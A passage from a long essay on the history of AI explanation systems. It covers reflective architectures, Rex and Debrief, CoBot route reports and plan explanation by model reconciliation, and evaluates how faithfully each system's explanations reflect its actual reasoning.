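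- *Inference knowledge* describes how to use those facts, for instance to get from a symptom to a possible cause.
- *Task knowledge* puts the inferences in order, such as checking the likeliest subsystem first.

These are close to what a system needs to give a justification and a strategic explanation. Clancey had similarly separated medical facts from strategy in NEOMYCIN. The REFLECT researchers developed two formal languages, MODEL-K and (ML)2, so that a computer could interpret such models.

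The prototypes covered four tasks: assessing whether a problem was within a system's competence, reasoning under a time limit, replacing an unsolvable problem with a similar but easier one, and combining several expert systems. In one experiment, the researchers joined existing diagnostic systems into a much more powerful one without modifying any of them. CORDIS reports that adding a reflective component usually required little or no change to the original system.

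Explanation is not among these tasks, although it was one of the abilities that motivated the project. The competence prototypes came closest to providing it. An operator can use a warning that a case is outside a system's competence, even without further explanation. But the CORDIS summary gives no figures for how often such warnings were right and describes no trials with users.

The abstract model also lacked the main advantage of 3-Lisp, where the language's design kept the model and the running system largely matched. In REFLECT, the expert system did not run from the model, so the two could disagree. Engineers had to keep them matched on each new system, and the project's guidelines had to cover how to do this.

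I think this trade-off explains more about the outcome than any other factor. A self-model that runs the program is accurate, but it is expressed in the terms the program needs to run. Someone can write a separate self-model in terms people use, but then someone has to make sure it stays true. Fisher later proposed that autonomous systems have a small component that makes the important choices from explicit reasons. This avoids the trade-off for that component alone, because people can read the part that actually runs.

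### The danger of paradox

Logic also limits what a program can describe about itself. In MIRI's *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, Bolander, a logician at the Technical University of Denmark, explains a problem with representing a program's own knowledge. One natural approach is to treat "known" as a property of sentences, just as "red" is a property of objects. The language can then express the sentence S: "This program does not know S."

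Let S be the sentence "The program does not know S." Suppose the program knows S. Whatever it knows is true, so it does not know S, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore the program does not know S, which is what S states, so the argument has proved S. If the program can follow the argument, it knows S after all. In standard logic, this contradiction lets the program prove anything. The logician Richard Montague showed that the contradiction follows from fairly reasonable, though idealised, assumptions about knowledge.

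Bolander prefers to solve this with modal logic, in which "the program knows that" is an operator placed in front of a sentence. Knowledge then comes in layers, starting with knowledge about the world, then knowledge about that knowledge, and so on. No sentence can refer to itself, which rules out S. People seem to manage with only a few layers. Children master the second at around four, and adults seldom go beyond the third or fourth.

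A drawback of this solution is that the simplest modal logics cannot express "some of my beliefs are false", because that sentence refers to beliefs in general without naming them. An operator might well want a system to represent its own fallibility. Richer modal logics can express such sentences, but they take more computation.

Paradoxes of self-reference do not explain what happened to 3-Lisp or 3-KRS. Smith considered self-referential sentences but set them aside, because in 3-Lisp the whole process refers to its own parts, and the levels keep a description separate from what it describes. 3-KRS did not use a logic of knowledge. Paradox matters more for agents that use logic to reason about what they know, and Bolander thought it had already pushed researchers towards modal logic. In 2014 he knew of no such agents in industrial or government use.

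Logicians have also found safe ways for a theory to include statements about its own sentences. *Automating Induction by Reflection*, a later paper on automated theorem proving, adds a truth predicate to a theory "conservatively", which means that the larger theory proves nothing new in the original language. The aim is to help theorem provers with mathematical induction, not to explain their decisions.

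### What survived

The reflective tower went out of fashion, but reflection became an ordinary part of programming. Mitchell Wand and Daniel Friedman showed that a useful form of reflection needs no tower. HOPL's *3-LISP*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, lists 3-KRS as a descendant of Smith's design and CLOS, the object system of Common Lisp, as one of the designs it influenced. Widely used languages such as Java and Python now let a program inspect its own classes and methods. Programmers use this mostly for testing, debugging and connecting software components.

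The idea of a self-improving program also continued. In MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, describes a system called Sleight that replaces the tower of interpreters with a "reflective bungalow", a single interpreter with a stack of saved interpreter states. It moves up a level by taking a state off the stack and continuing from there, and moves down by putting its current state on the stack. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program could interrupt itself for inspection at about 50 million points a second.

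Steunebrink built Sleight as a platform for a Gödel machine, a program with one part that solves problems and another that searches for improvements to any of the machine's code, including its own. The search part may make a change only after proving that the change will be beneficial in the long run, by a measure the designers supplied. The proof would be a faithful record of why the machine changed itself, since the machine could not have made the change without it, but it might not be short or readable. The implementation was still in progress when Steunebrink described it.

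Steunebrink thought that for such a system to develop safely, people would probably have to spend a lot of time with it, test it occasionally, as schools test children, and correct it where necessary.

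## Rex and Debrief: working out the explanation after the decision

MYCIN, NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN took their explanations from the rules or design records that had produced the program's behaviour. In the early 1990s, Rex and Debrief instead produced *reconstructive explanations*, which were worked out only after the decision, by a process separate from the one that had made the decision. Rex's designers chose this method because they thought a trace was the wrong thing to give a user, while Debrief's designer chose it because a simulated fighter pilot was too complicated for the earlier methods.

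### How Rex explained a failing dam

Wick and Thompson (1992) argued in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* that existing explanations were little more than traces, and suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. Wick (1994) wrote in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* that XPLAIN's explanations were excellent, but that the information in them also seemed best suited to the engineer.

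Rex left the expert system as it was and added a second program with its own knowledge. In Wick and Thompson's example, the expert system looks for the cause of excessive load on a concrete dam and concludes that water is washing away the soil underneath. Rex starts from this conclusion and a few cues, which are facts that the expert system used or inferred. Here the cues are broken pipes in the foundation, slow drainage, high upward water pressure on the base, and the dam's downstream sliding.

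*A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes how Rex used such material. Rex compared the cues with a high-level map of the subject, which showed the possible moves from one hypothesis to another and the cues and goals that each move required. It then searched backwards from the conclusion, using only moves that the cues supported, until it reached a state with no hypothesis. Finally, it arranged the moves as a story with a setting, theme, plot and resolution, and filled in English templates.

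In the dam example, Rex's account needs only one move, from no hypothesis to the hypothesis of erosion. The move follows a causal chain in which erosion breaks the pipes, the broken pipes slow the drainage, the trapped water raises the pressure under the dam, and the dam slides. An engineer can follow this without knowing anything about the expert system's rules.

Whoever wrote the explanatory knowledge determined its level of abstraction, and writing it took a lot of work because it amounted to a second knowledge base on the same subject. The approach spread a little. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes a German system that explained manufacturing plans without relying on the problem solver's trace.

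### Do experts explain themselves this way?

Wick defended reconstruction by comparing it with what human experts do. An expert who has solved a problem does not remember many details of how they solved it. When someone asks, the expert combines a partial memory with other knowledge, such as material from textbooks. Wick suggested that this freedom to use other knowledge may be part of why human explanations are so good.

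Psychologists had already found that such explanations can be wrong. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people misreported the causes of their own choices. In one, shoppers inspected four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether it might have had an effect, virtually all said no.

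In another experiment, volunteers memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions that seemed unrelated, such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the share of people who gave the related answer (the brand Tide, in this example) from 10% to 20%. People seldom mentioned the words when they explained their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

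Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing what did. Outsiders who only heard a description of the situation tended to give the same reasons as the people who had been in it. Such an explanation can still be correct, particularly when the real cause is obvious.

These results support Wick's description of how people explain themselves, but they weaken the case for building a machine that does the same. The comparison is also flawed because human experts reconstruct their reasoning for lack of a complete record, whereas an expert system can keep one. The better argument for Rex is that users cannot follow that record.

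### How far the story may depart from the trace

Suppose the expert system had concluded that erosion was the cause mainly from a rule about the type of soil under the dam, and had given the broken pipes very little weight. If Rex's cues included the pipes but not the soil, Rex could produce the same story about pipes, drainage and pressure. The story might be entirely true of the dam, but it would hide the reason for the program's conclusion. If the soil rule was wrong, the explanation would not help the engineer discover the error.

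How much this matters depends on what the engineer has to decide. An engineer who only needs to know whether this dam is eroding can inspect the pipes, so the account works as a justification and gives a way to refute the conclusion. But an engineer deciding whether to trust the program with the next dam needs to know about the soil rule. Rex's wording added to the problem by presenting the causal chain in the first person, as an investigation that had led "me" to the answer.

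Wick and Thompson controlled the gap between Rex's explanation and the expert system's reasoning with a set of constraints that filtered the cues before they reached the explanation program. Letting most cues through keeps the explanation close to what the expert system used, which suits an engineer looking for a fault, while letting only a few through leaves more room for a simple explanation. But the filter controls only which cues the program receives. Even if every cue got through, the links between them would still come from the explanatory knowledge.

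If the system's strategy was too complicated for a user, Wick was willing to let the explanation substitute a different strategy that the user would understand. The explanation then justifies the answer without claiming to describe how the program found it.

The separation had a benefit that a trace lacks. Wick pointed out that people often notice mistakes in their work while explaining it to someone else. Similarly, a separate process that tried to justify the rules a system had learned from experience might find exceptions that the learning had missed. This would work only if the process reported when it could not justify a rule, instead of finding another route to the same conclusion.

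### Debrief: running the decision again

Debrief explained the decisions of TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated fighter aircraft in military exercises. It consisted of rules in Soar, a software framework based on a theory of human cognition, and TacAir-Soar fired more than 6,000 of these rules in a typical run. In *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, Johnson (1994) considered a trace of those rules too detailed to be useful. NEOMYCIN's metarules and XPLAIN's stored design record were hard to apply to an agent that had to combine perception, planning, geometry and learning in real time.

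After a real mission, a pilot describes the engagement and justifies the main decisions. Debrief let users question the simulated pilot in the same way. In Johnson's example, the pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on its radar. A radar plane, the E2C, confirms that the aircraft is hostile. The pilot closes in, destroys it with a missile and resumes the patrol. Debrief prints a summary of the mission, and the user selects the line "I started using my weapons" and asks for an explanation. Debrief finds one as follows:

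1. During the mission, it has stored each decision that a developer marked as explainable, along with every fact that had changed since the previous stored event.
2. It uses these records to rebuild the situation as the pilot represented it when it decided to use its weapons.
3. It runs TacAir-Soar's own decision rules on a copy of that situation, with the connection to the flight simulator switched off. If they choose to use weapons again, the rebuilt situation is good enough to experiment on.
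4. It removes one fact and runs the rules again. If they now choose a different action, that fact mattered. If the fact is a complex one, such as the enemy aircraft, Debrief goes on to test each part of its description.

Debrief reran this decision seven times on altered situations. Two reruns showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and five showed which facts about it mattered. These included that the pilot knew the aircraft was hostile, that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and that the pilot had already chosen a path for the intercept. Debrief also reported that in a slightly different situation the pilot might have flown towards the enemy to reduce the distance.

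The user could then ask why the pilot believed the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief answered that the aircraft was known to be hostile, that the pilot had identified it electronically, and that the E2C had confirmed the identification.

Developers chose the vocabulary of these answers when they listed the facts to record and the decisions to explain. They did not have to specify which facts affected which decisions, because Debrief worked that out from the reruns. The answers left out the individual rules, since each test compared only a set of facts with the action that followed. Soar also turned the result of each rerun into a new rule, so Debrief needed fewer reruns to explain similar decisions later.

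### What a rerun guarantees and what it misses

Debrief worked out its explanations afterwards, as Rex did, but it used the rules that had made the decision to choose what went into the explanation. It named a fact only if removing that fact from the rebuilt situation changed the pilot's choice. Rex had no such test. Applied to the dam, Debrief's method would remove the broken pipes, find that the expert system still diagnosed erosion, and leave the pipes out of the explanation. A similar test on the stocking shoppers would be to move the pairs around and see whether the shoppers' choices changed.

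Johnson acknowledged, however, that Debrief might miss the cause of a decision that depended on the absence of something. If a pilot fired because no friendly aircraft was nearby, Debrief would have no fact to remove. Developers could avoid this by recording the absence as an explicit value, such as "unknown", but they had to think of it in advance.

Removing facts one at a time has another weakness. Suppose a pilot would treat an aircraft as hostile if the radar plane confirmed it or if the aircraft opened fire, and both have happened. Removing either fact does not change the decision, because the other is enough, so the explanation would leave out both. Debrief would have to remove both at once to find that the decision depended on them, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of facts.

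A rerun also tests the agent's current rules. If the agent has learned something since the decision, or a programmer has corrected a rule, Debrief may explain the decision using rules that didn't produce it. Debrief checks that the current rules still produce the same action, which would catch some of these cases, but not those in which the new rules produce the same action for a different reason.

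Even a perfect set of reruns cannot justify a decision. Debrief could establish that the pilot would not have fired without confirmation from the E2C, but not why a pilot should wait for that confirmation, because the reason was not in the facts or the rules.

Johnson tried out Debrief with fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve, who found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's behaviour and gained confidence in it. They often wanted to question the statements in Debrief's answers, so Johnson added the ability to explain beliefs. Debrief's clumsy English did not bother them much. The trials were informal and meant to guide development. Johnson gives no figures for how often the pilots found a mistake in the agent, which would have been better evidence than their confidence.

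### Why the work thinned out

In 1994, Wick expected many results on reconstructive explanation over the next few years. Most participants at a 1993 workshop had agreed that explaining was a primary task of an expert system, on the same level as solving the problem. That idea had caused heated arguments at workshops in 1988 and 1990.

Confalonieri and colleagues date the decline of interest in explanation to the years after the mid-1980s, when expert systems also declined. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, puts the end of the classical period in the early 1990s, a date that fits Rex and Debrief better.

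Both accounts link interest in explanation to the success of the systems it served. Researchers who stayed with knowledge-based systems in the 1990s turned to ontologies (shared vocabularies for describing a subject) and reusable problem-solving methods. Both approaches kept facts about a subject separate from the procedure for using them, as the better explanation systems had done. But Preece notes that researchers working on them generally did not study explanation.

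Developers also found that a trace was little help with the hardest bugs, which came from unexpected interactions between many rules. According to Preece, this led to research on checking rule bases directly for errors. Machine learning then became the main approach in much of AI, and a trained neural network has no rules to translate into English. From the late 1990s, machine learning researchers preferred the term "interpretable" systems.

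The work of writing down extra knowledge, which had limited commercial shells to the trace, probably mattered too. Debrief avoided much of this work, but it relied on features of Soar that most other systems lacked. Preece concludes that the period established solid principles but did not completely solve the problem.

### "Explainable AI" in an army training game

Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso used the name "explainable AI" in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004). They worked on *Full Spectrum Command*, a computer game that trained US Army captains to command about 120 light infantry soldiers in a town. The captain gave orders to platoons of roughly 30 to 50 soldiers. The program divided each order into tasks for smaller and smaller groups, until individual soldiers moved into position in a room. As a result, captains could not always see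 how their orders led to the soldiers' actions, and might blame the program for their own mistakes.

The game logged thousands or tens of thousands of events during each mission, which lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. Afterwards, the explanation system used fixed rules to select events from the log for the captain's attention. It marked nine types of event on a timeline, such as a death, a platoon's first contact with the enemy, or the completion of a platoon's task. The captain could also click on a soldier during the replay and pick one of five questions from a menu.

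The questions covered the platoon's mission, progress, organisation, numbers and ammunition. In one sample answer, the second platoon's mission was to clear a building by first securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building. None of the five questions was about why the platoon acted as it did. Unlike Debrief, the system did not rerun decisions with altered facts. Van Lent and colleagues acknowledged that it could not explain to a captain why the platoon had to secure the perimeter first, because the program carried out the steps by rote. Their preferred remedy was to generate both the behaviour and the explanation from the same basic principles, much as XPLAIN had done.

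Early versions also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The designers removed these answers, partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and partly because the answers showed that the soldiers did not always follow army doctrine. Someone who only watched the soldiers would not notice the differences. It made some sense for a game that taught doctrine not to present a wrong procedure as an example. But the answers had exposed a real fault in the program, and removing them hid the fault from the captains without changing how the soldiers behaved.

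The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, and 60% of the soldiers thought it had high training value. The published results did not mention the explanations, so they do not show whether captains learned anything from them.

### What an agent should be able to report

By 2017, autonomous robots had made the problem more pressing, and Langley and colleagues set out four things that an agent should be able to do after a long period of activity. They called the general ability "explainable agency". They named Debrief and the army game as the most relevant earlier work, and the two systems compare with the list as follows:

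| Ability | Debrief | *Full Spectrum Command* |
|---|---|---|
| Explain choices made while planning, including the alternatives and what the agent expected from each | Named an alternative action, but the pilot did not generate plans of its own | No; the captain wrote the plan, and the program applied stored procedures |
| Report its actions at different levels of abstraction | Summarised the mission and answered questions about single statements | Described a platoon's task and the next level of sub-tasks |
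| Explain how events departed from the plan, how it adapted, and what it would have done in other situations | Reported what it might have done if certain facts had been missing | Reported the status of tasks and the number of casualties |
| Communicate in terms of familiar beliefs, goals and activities | Used pilots' terms | Used infantry terms |

Langley and colleagues say both systems handled questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, but van Lent and colleagues say theirs ran no "what if" simulations. The third ability is also broader than anything Debrief attempted, since it includes suggesting what course of action would have been better in hindsight.

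Langley and colleagues knew of no system that had all four abilities. They thought that much of the necessary technology already existed in automated planning, question answering and methods for storing an agent's experiences, and that the remaining difficulty was combining it. The largest gap was in explaining the choices an agent makes while it plans.

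## Robots and planners: choosing what to tell this operator

Debrief and the army training game gave the same answer to everyone who asked the same question, and neither program had plans of its own to explain. Later researchers in robotics and automated planning worked on both problems.

### One journey, 36 possible reports

CoBots are wheeled robots that carry objects and guide visitors around office buildings at Carnegie Mellon University. They have a basket but no arms, so they ask people nearby to press lift buttons. By 2015, four of them had travelled more than 1,000 kilometres, often out of sight of the people responsible for them.

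The robots keep logs, but these are too detailed for someone waiting at an office door to use. Perera and Veloso (2018), in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, describe logs that record more than 50 streams of messages at 60 hertz. If each stream carries 60 messages a second, a 75-second trip along one floor produces more than 225,000 messages.

People also want different things from the log. In *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions* (Marquart, 2016), Manuela Veloso, who leads the research, says a developer might expect a long account that includes battery levels, while a visitor might only want to know how long it takes to get from one office to another.

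Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, therefore gave the robot's reports three settings:

- *Abstraction* is the vocabulary. The four levels are map coordinates; angles, distances and times; turns and straight stretches; and landmarks such as corridors and kitchens.
- *Specificity* is the amount of detail. The robot can give an overview, a summary of each floor, or an account of every stretch.
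- *Locality* is the part of the journey to cover, which can be the whole route, one building or floor, or the area around one landmark.

The settings allow 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 reports of the same journey. To produce one, the program chooses the vocabulary, labels the points on the route, cuts out the part the listener wants, divides it into stretches and fills in a sentence template for each. Here is one journey at two settings:

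| Setting | Report |
|---|---|
| Landmarks, whole route, every stretch | The robot started from office 3201, went along the 3200 corridor, took the lift to the seventh floor, crossed the bridge, passed the kitchen, went along the 7400 corridor and reached office 7416 |
| Distances and times, seventh floor only, overview | "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor" |

Rosenthal and colleagues generated all 36 reports for each of 24 routes. The detailed accounts averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the overviews averaged 10 to 18. So the settings changed the length of the reports, but the test involved no listeners.

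The templates could insert only what was on the map or in the route, which kept out invented details. The program accepted either a planned route or a completed one but did not yet distinguish between them. A report made from the plan would describe the robot crossing the bridge even if the robot had found it closed and turned back.

None of the 36 reports gives a reason. *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (Selvaraj, 2017) distinguishes a description, such as "I reached here via the Fifth Avenue", from an explanation, which would add that this was the shortest path. An office worker asking why the robot was late could find out which stretch took the time, but not what held it up.

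### Asking for more or less

Few people would set three controls to ask a robot a question, so the group tried to work out the settings from requests in ordinary English. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy*, a collection of the group's work (Veloso, 2017), includes the results. One hundred people online imagined the robot had just arrived at their office. Each wrote a request for a certain kind of report, such as a thorough one, then saw a sample and asked for the opposite kind. Each person did this 12 times, which produced 2,400 requests in total.

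The group trained a program to sort the requests into six types, one for each end of each setting. The best version was right 73% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. But the instructions contained words such as "thoroughly" and "briefly", which may have made the requests easier to sort than requests from people who simply met the robot in a corridor.

In a demonstration, a user asks the robot to say exactly how it got there, and it lists every stretch of the route with its time. The user then asks only about the open area, and the robot describes only that part. When the user asks for that description in terms of what the robot computed, it gives map coordinates.

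Seven people then tried the system in 84 exchanges. The experimenters told them which way to move a setting, and they chose the words:

| How the program sorted the request | Report matched what the user expected | Almost matched | Did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly (46) | 32 | 6 | 8 |
| Incorrectly (38) | 8 | 6 | 24 |

The group put the success rate at 64%. This figure includes all 46 correctly sorted requests, even the eight where the user said the report did not match, and the eight lucky matches in the second row. Users judged that the report matched in 40 exchanges, or 48%, and almost matched in another 12. This rate is tolerable in conversation, where a user can correct a wrong guess by asking again, but it would be a serious problem for an operator with only seconds to act.

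The method also depends on listeners knowing what to ask about. If the robot spent ten minutes stuck beside the lift, an overview would include that time in the total, and the listener would have to think to ask about the lift. The group's coloured lights partly address this problem by showing, without anyone asking, how far a task has progressed, that something is in the way, or that the robot needs help. People who watched videos of the robot from a distance understood its state better when the lights were on.

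### Answers a user can check

Perera and Veloso let users query the logs directly about the time and distance of past tasks. The program turns a question into a search plus an operation, such as finding the largest value or the average. If it does not recognise a phrase, it prompts the user for the meaning and stores the answer. Starting with no stored phrases, it could eventually handle about five questions out of seven without help or mistakes.

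They also proposed "checkable answers", which include enough of the calculation for a user to verify the result. When asked about its shortest task, the robot gives the duration, 42 seconds, along with the date, the offices it passed and the time at each, from 1:41:01 to 1:41:43.

Another of their sample answers accidentally shows why this is useful. The robot reports 14 escort tasks that took 2,163 seconds in total, with an average of 145.50 seconds. Dividing 2,163 by 14 gives 154.5. The error is probably a misprint in the paper, but a reader who saw only the average could not have noticed it.

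People had to write the templates and label the maps by hand, which made the method hard to extend. Zhu, Perera and colleagues applied narration to a humanoid robot doing kitchen tasks (*Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*). More recently, *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) presented RONAR, which uses a large language model to turn a robot's sensor data into a narrative. RONAR announces what the robot is doing, analyses failures and helps a person get the robot working again. It outperformed earlier methods and made recovery from failures more efficient.

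A language model can describe events that no template covers. Unlike a template, it can also invent a reason for what the robot did. For example, it can write that the robot stopped because the floor was wet when the log and sensor data contain nothing about the floor.

### The smallest correction that makes the plan look right

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, usually at the lowest cost. It works from a model of the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that a plan puzzles people mainly when their own model of the task differs from the planner's. The planner should therefore explain the plan by correcting the listener's model, but only as far as necessary.

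Let R be the robot's model and H the operator's. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the best plan in that model. The operator needs an explanation when:

- C(π, R) = C\*(R), so the plan is the best one in the robot's model
- C(π, H) > C\*(H), so the operator's model contains a better one

An explanation is a set of corrections E, all taken from the robot's model, such that the plan π is also the best one in the operator's corrected model, H + E. Formally, C(π, H + E) = C\*(H + E). The smallest such set is the "minimally complete" explanation.

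Suppose a robot is searching a damaged building and has to reach a room. A corridor leads there in 4 minutes, a service passage in 6 and a detour in 9. The robot takes the detour. The operator, who has the map from before the accident, is wrong about three things:

1. Rubble blocks the corridor, which the operator believes is clear.
2. The gate to the passage is open, but the operator believes it is locked.
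3. Water has flooded the passage, which the operator believes is dry.

The operator's best route depends on which corrections the robot gives:

| Corrections | Corridor | Passage | Detour | Operator's best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 min | Locked | 9 min | Corridor |
| Rubble | Blocked | Locked | 9 min | Detour |
| Gate and flood | 4 min | Flooded | 9 min | Corridor |
| Rubble and gate | Blocked | 6 min | 9 min | Passage |
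| Rubble and flood | Blocked | Locked and flooded | 9 min | Detour |
| All three | Blocked | Flooded | 9 min | Detour |

Telling the operator about the rubble is enough, so the robot should mention only that. The fourth row shows that adding a true fact can make an explanation worse. An operator who learns about both the rubble and the gate expects the robot to take the passage.

The shortest explanation has this weakness too. If the operator later learns that the gate is open, perhaps from the explanation of another plan, the detour will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues define a "monotonic" explanation as one that no further correction can undo. Here it would include both the rubble and the flood. The choice between the shortest and the monotonic explanation depends on whether avoiding later confusion justifies giving the operator one more fact.

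Finding the smallest set can take a lot of computation. The number of possible subsets grows from 8 for three differences to more than a million for 20, and testing each subset requires finding the best plan in the corrected model. The 2017 paper describes a search that looks first at differences affecting the actions in either the robot's plan or the operator's, as well as faster approximate methods.

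The robot could avoid having to explain itself by doing what the operator expects, which planning researchers call "explicable" planning. But the expected plan may be less efficient or, as with the blocked corridor, impossible.

### Is the smallest correction the real reason?

Every correction comes from the model the planner used, so the explanation cannot contain facts invented to persuade the operator. It covers why the plan is best given that model, but not how the planner found it. For most operators, knowing why the plan is best is more useful than knowing how the planner found it.

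The correction may also be only one of several sufficient reasons. Suppose a locked door also blocks the corridor, and the operator doesn't know about it either. The rubble and the door would be equally short explanations. Debrief, which removed one fact at a time, would have named neither, because the robot would still take the detour if only one of them were removed. Model reconciliation names one of them, but its definition does not determine which. An operator with a key would rather hear about the door first than discover it after clearing the rubble. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that users value formally equivalent corrections differently.

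A more serious limitation is that the method treats the robot's model as correct. If a sensor registers smoke as rubble, the operator will receive a short explanation that is faithful to the robot's model and will believe something false as a result. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the operator could instead dispute the explanation and have the robot's model changed, but their algorithm corrects only the operator's model.

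The method also assumes that the robot has the operator's model, in the same formal language as its own, and that the operator is as good at planning as the machine. The first assumption is reasonable if the operator is using a map that the robot also has, but much less so if other people have been radioing in reports. The second is easy to satisfy when there are three routes to compare, but a person who learns one new fact about a 50-step plan may still not see that the plan is the best available. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the approach, keeps the same basic definition.

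### What people chose to explain

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a paper also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, compared the method with what people do by asking students to take the robot's part. For each of 12 plans, the students saw the plan, the true map of a building and a teammate's outdated map. They had to mark corrections on the teammate's map to show that the plan worked and was the best one.

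Most of the 12 students who received only those instructions corrected every difference. Ten others also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can produce the explanations the algorithm computes, but in this study they generally did so only when asked to be brief. The maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so listing everything was easy. An operator's working conditions are closer to the second group's.

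Participants agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words. This suggests that a list of corrected facts leaves out something people want to say, perhaps how the facts lead to the plan.

The students gave explanations, so the results do not show what helps someone who receives one. To study that, the researchers designed a game in which the player sees the robot's plan with an explanation and judges whether the plan is the best or merely workable.

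### When the operator names the alternative

A planner does not need a model of the operator's beliefs if the operator states the alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a question such as "why didn't you use the corridor?" as a new constraint on the planning problem. The planner then searches for a plan that satisfies the constraint, and the operator can compare it with the original.

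Suppose the robot could clear the rubble in 11 minutes. The corridor would then take 11 + 4 = 15 minutes, so the robot's answer is that the detour is faster, at 9 minutes against 15. An operator who thinks the rubble would take less time to clear can challenge the 15-minute figure.

This approach requires less guesswork about the operator than model reconciliation, but the operator has to ask the right question. It also tells the operator less when the constraint makes the task impossible. If the robot cannot clear the rubble, for example, the new search finds no plan, and explaining why requires another method.

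Both methods produce formal output that someone has to put into words. In one of the 2017 paper's examples, a robot called Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves. A person who does not know this wonders why the robot wastes time on its arm. The person's model differs from the robot's in three ways, but it is enough to tell them that moving requires a tucked arm.

A language model could easily turn that into "I tuck my arm in so that I don't fall over." The added reason is true, since Fetch can topple with its arm out. But the planner's model contains only the requirement, not anything about balance, so the sentence would justify the action with a reason that played no part in the planner's choice. It would be safer to have the language model reword the correction and to label any added reason as background. This is possible here because a program or a person can compare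 the sentence with the planner's output.

### Agents built from beliefs, goals and intentions

A belief-desire-intention agent makes decisions using explicit lists of what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the most widely used design for agents that plan ahead. An explanation can come straight from these lists. For example, a robot went to the charging station because it wanted to finish its round and believed its battery was too low.

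Michael Fisher's small decision-making component, which chooses among options from separate planners, uses this design. Engineers can try to prove properties of both its choices and its reasons for them. Fisher told MIRI that he wanted to verify, for example, that when someone asks the robot a question, there is at least an 80% chance that it believes it has received the request and then intends to reply within 30 seconds. In 2014, his group could verify statements about an agent's beliefs and intentions or statements about probabilities, but was still working on combining the two.

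Such an agent can explain why it chose one of three routes, but not why the planner offered only those three. It would need something like the contrastive method to explain that.

Sado and colleagues also review ARTUE, an agent that compares events with its plan's predictions. When they differ, it infers a hidden cause and may adopt a new goal. The agent needs this explanation for its own reasoning, so it could give the same explanation to an operator who asks why it abandoned the plan. Explaining such a change is close to one of the abilities that Langley and colleagues found missing in earlier systems.

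*Explaining Explaining* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a related design with a simulated ground robot and drone. A man called Danny asks them to find the keys he lost in his apartment. The ground robot's plan for finding lost objects requires the object's type, its features and where someone last saw it. Danny has given only the type, so the robot asks him for the other two. Panels on the screen show this reasoning in English as it happens.

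The robots use compass directions, so "north of the couch" is a good description for the drone. For Danny, the robot changes this to "behind the couch", on the assumption that most people prefer relative directions rather than on anything specific to him. Nirenburg and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an explanation to a particular person remains difficult.

### When perception is a neural network

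These agents increasingly get their beliefs from neural networks. Nirenburg and colleagues use machine learning to recognise objects and control movement. They leave those parts unexplained, and think nobody needs a robot to explain how it keeps its balance. They use language models only where no explanation is needed or where errors would not make the agent unreliable.

That is reasonable for balance but less so for recognising objects. Suppose the vision network mistakes a bottle opener for Danny's keys, and the robot stops searching and reports that it has found them. The report faithfully explains why the robot stopped, and a proof that it stops only when it believes it has found the object would still hold. But neither the explanation nor the proof covers how the robot came to its false belief.

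Selvaraj tried to explain one such belief. A CoBot leaving a lift used a neural network to recognise the floor from a camera image. The network was right on every image in a newly collected test set. To explain an answer, the program found the regions of the image that had most influenced the network. A second network then named the objects in those regions, and the program put the names into a sentence.

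Selvaraj compared several ways of finding the important regions, using hybrid images that kept only the highest-ranked pixels sharp and blurred the rest. If the floor network still recognises the floor from such an image, those pixels probably did matter. But this does not test whether the second network's label for a region describes what the floor network responded to. The second network might label a region "chair" when the floor network was responding to the colour of the carpet beneath it. An operator would then expect the robot to get lost if someone moved the chair, when the real risk is that someone replaces the carpet.

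## Experiments with operators: what more information about the machine does

An operator who hears that a robot has found the keys or taken a detour still has to decide whether to believe it. Human-factors researchers have tested whether people make such decisions better when a system shows them more of its reasoning, a property the researchers call *transparency*.

Some experiments measure how much people like or trust the system. Others measure how well people understand it, either by asking them or by testing them with questions. The measure closest to an operator's job is performance, which is whether the person accepts the system's correct decisions and overrules its wrong ones.

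### What it is doing, why, and what it expects

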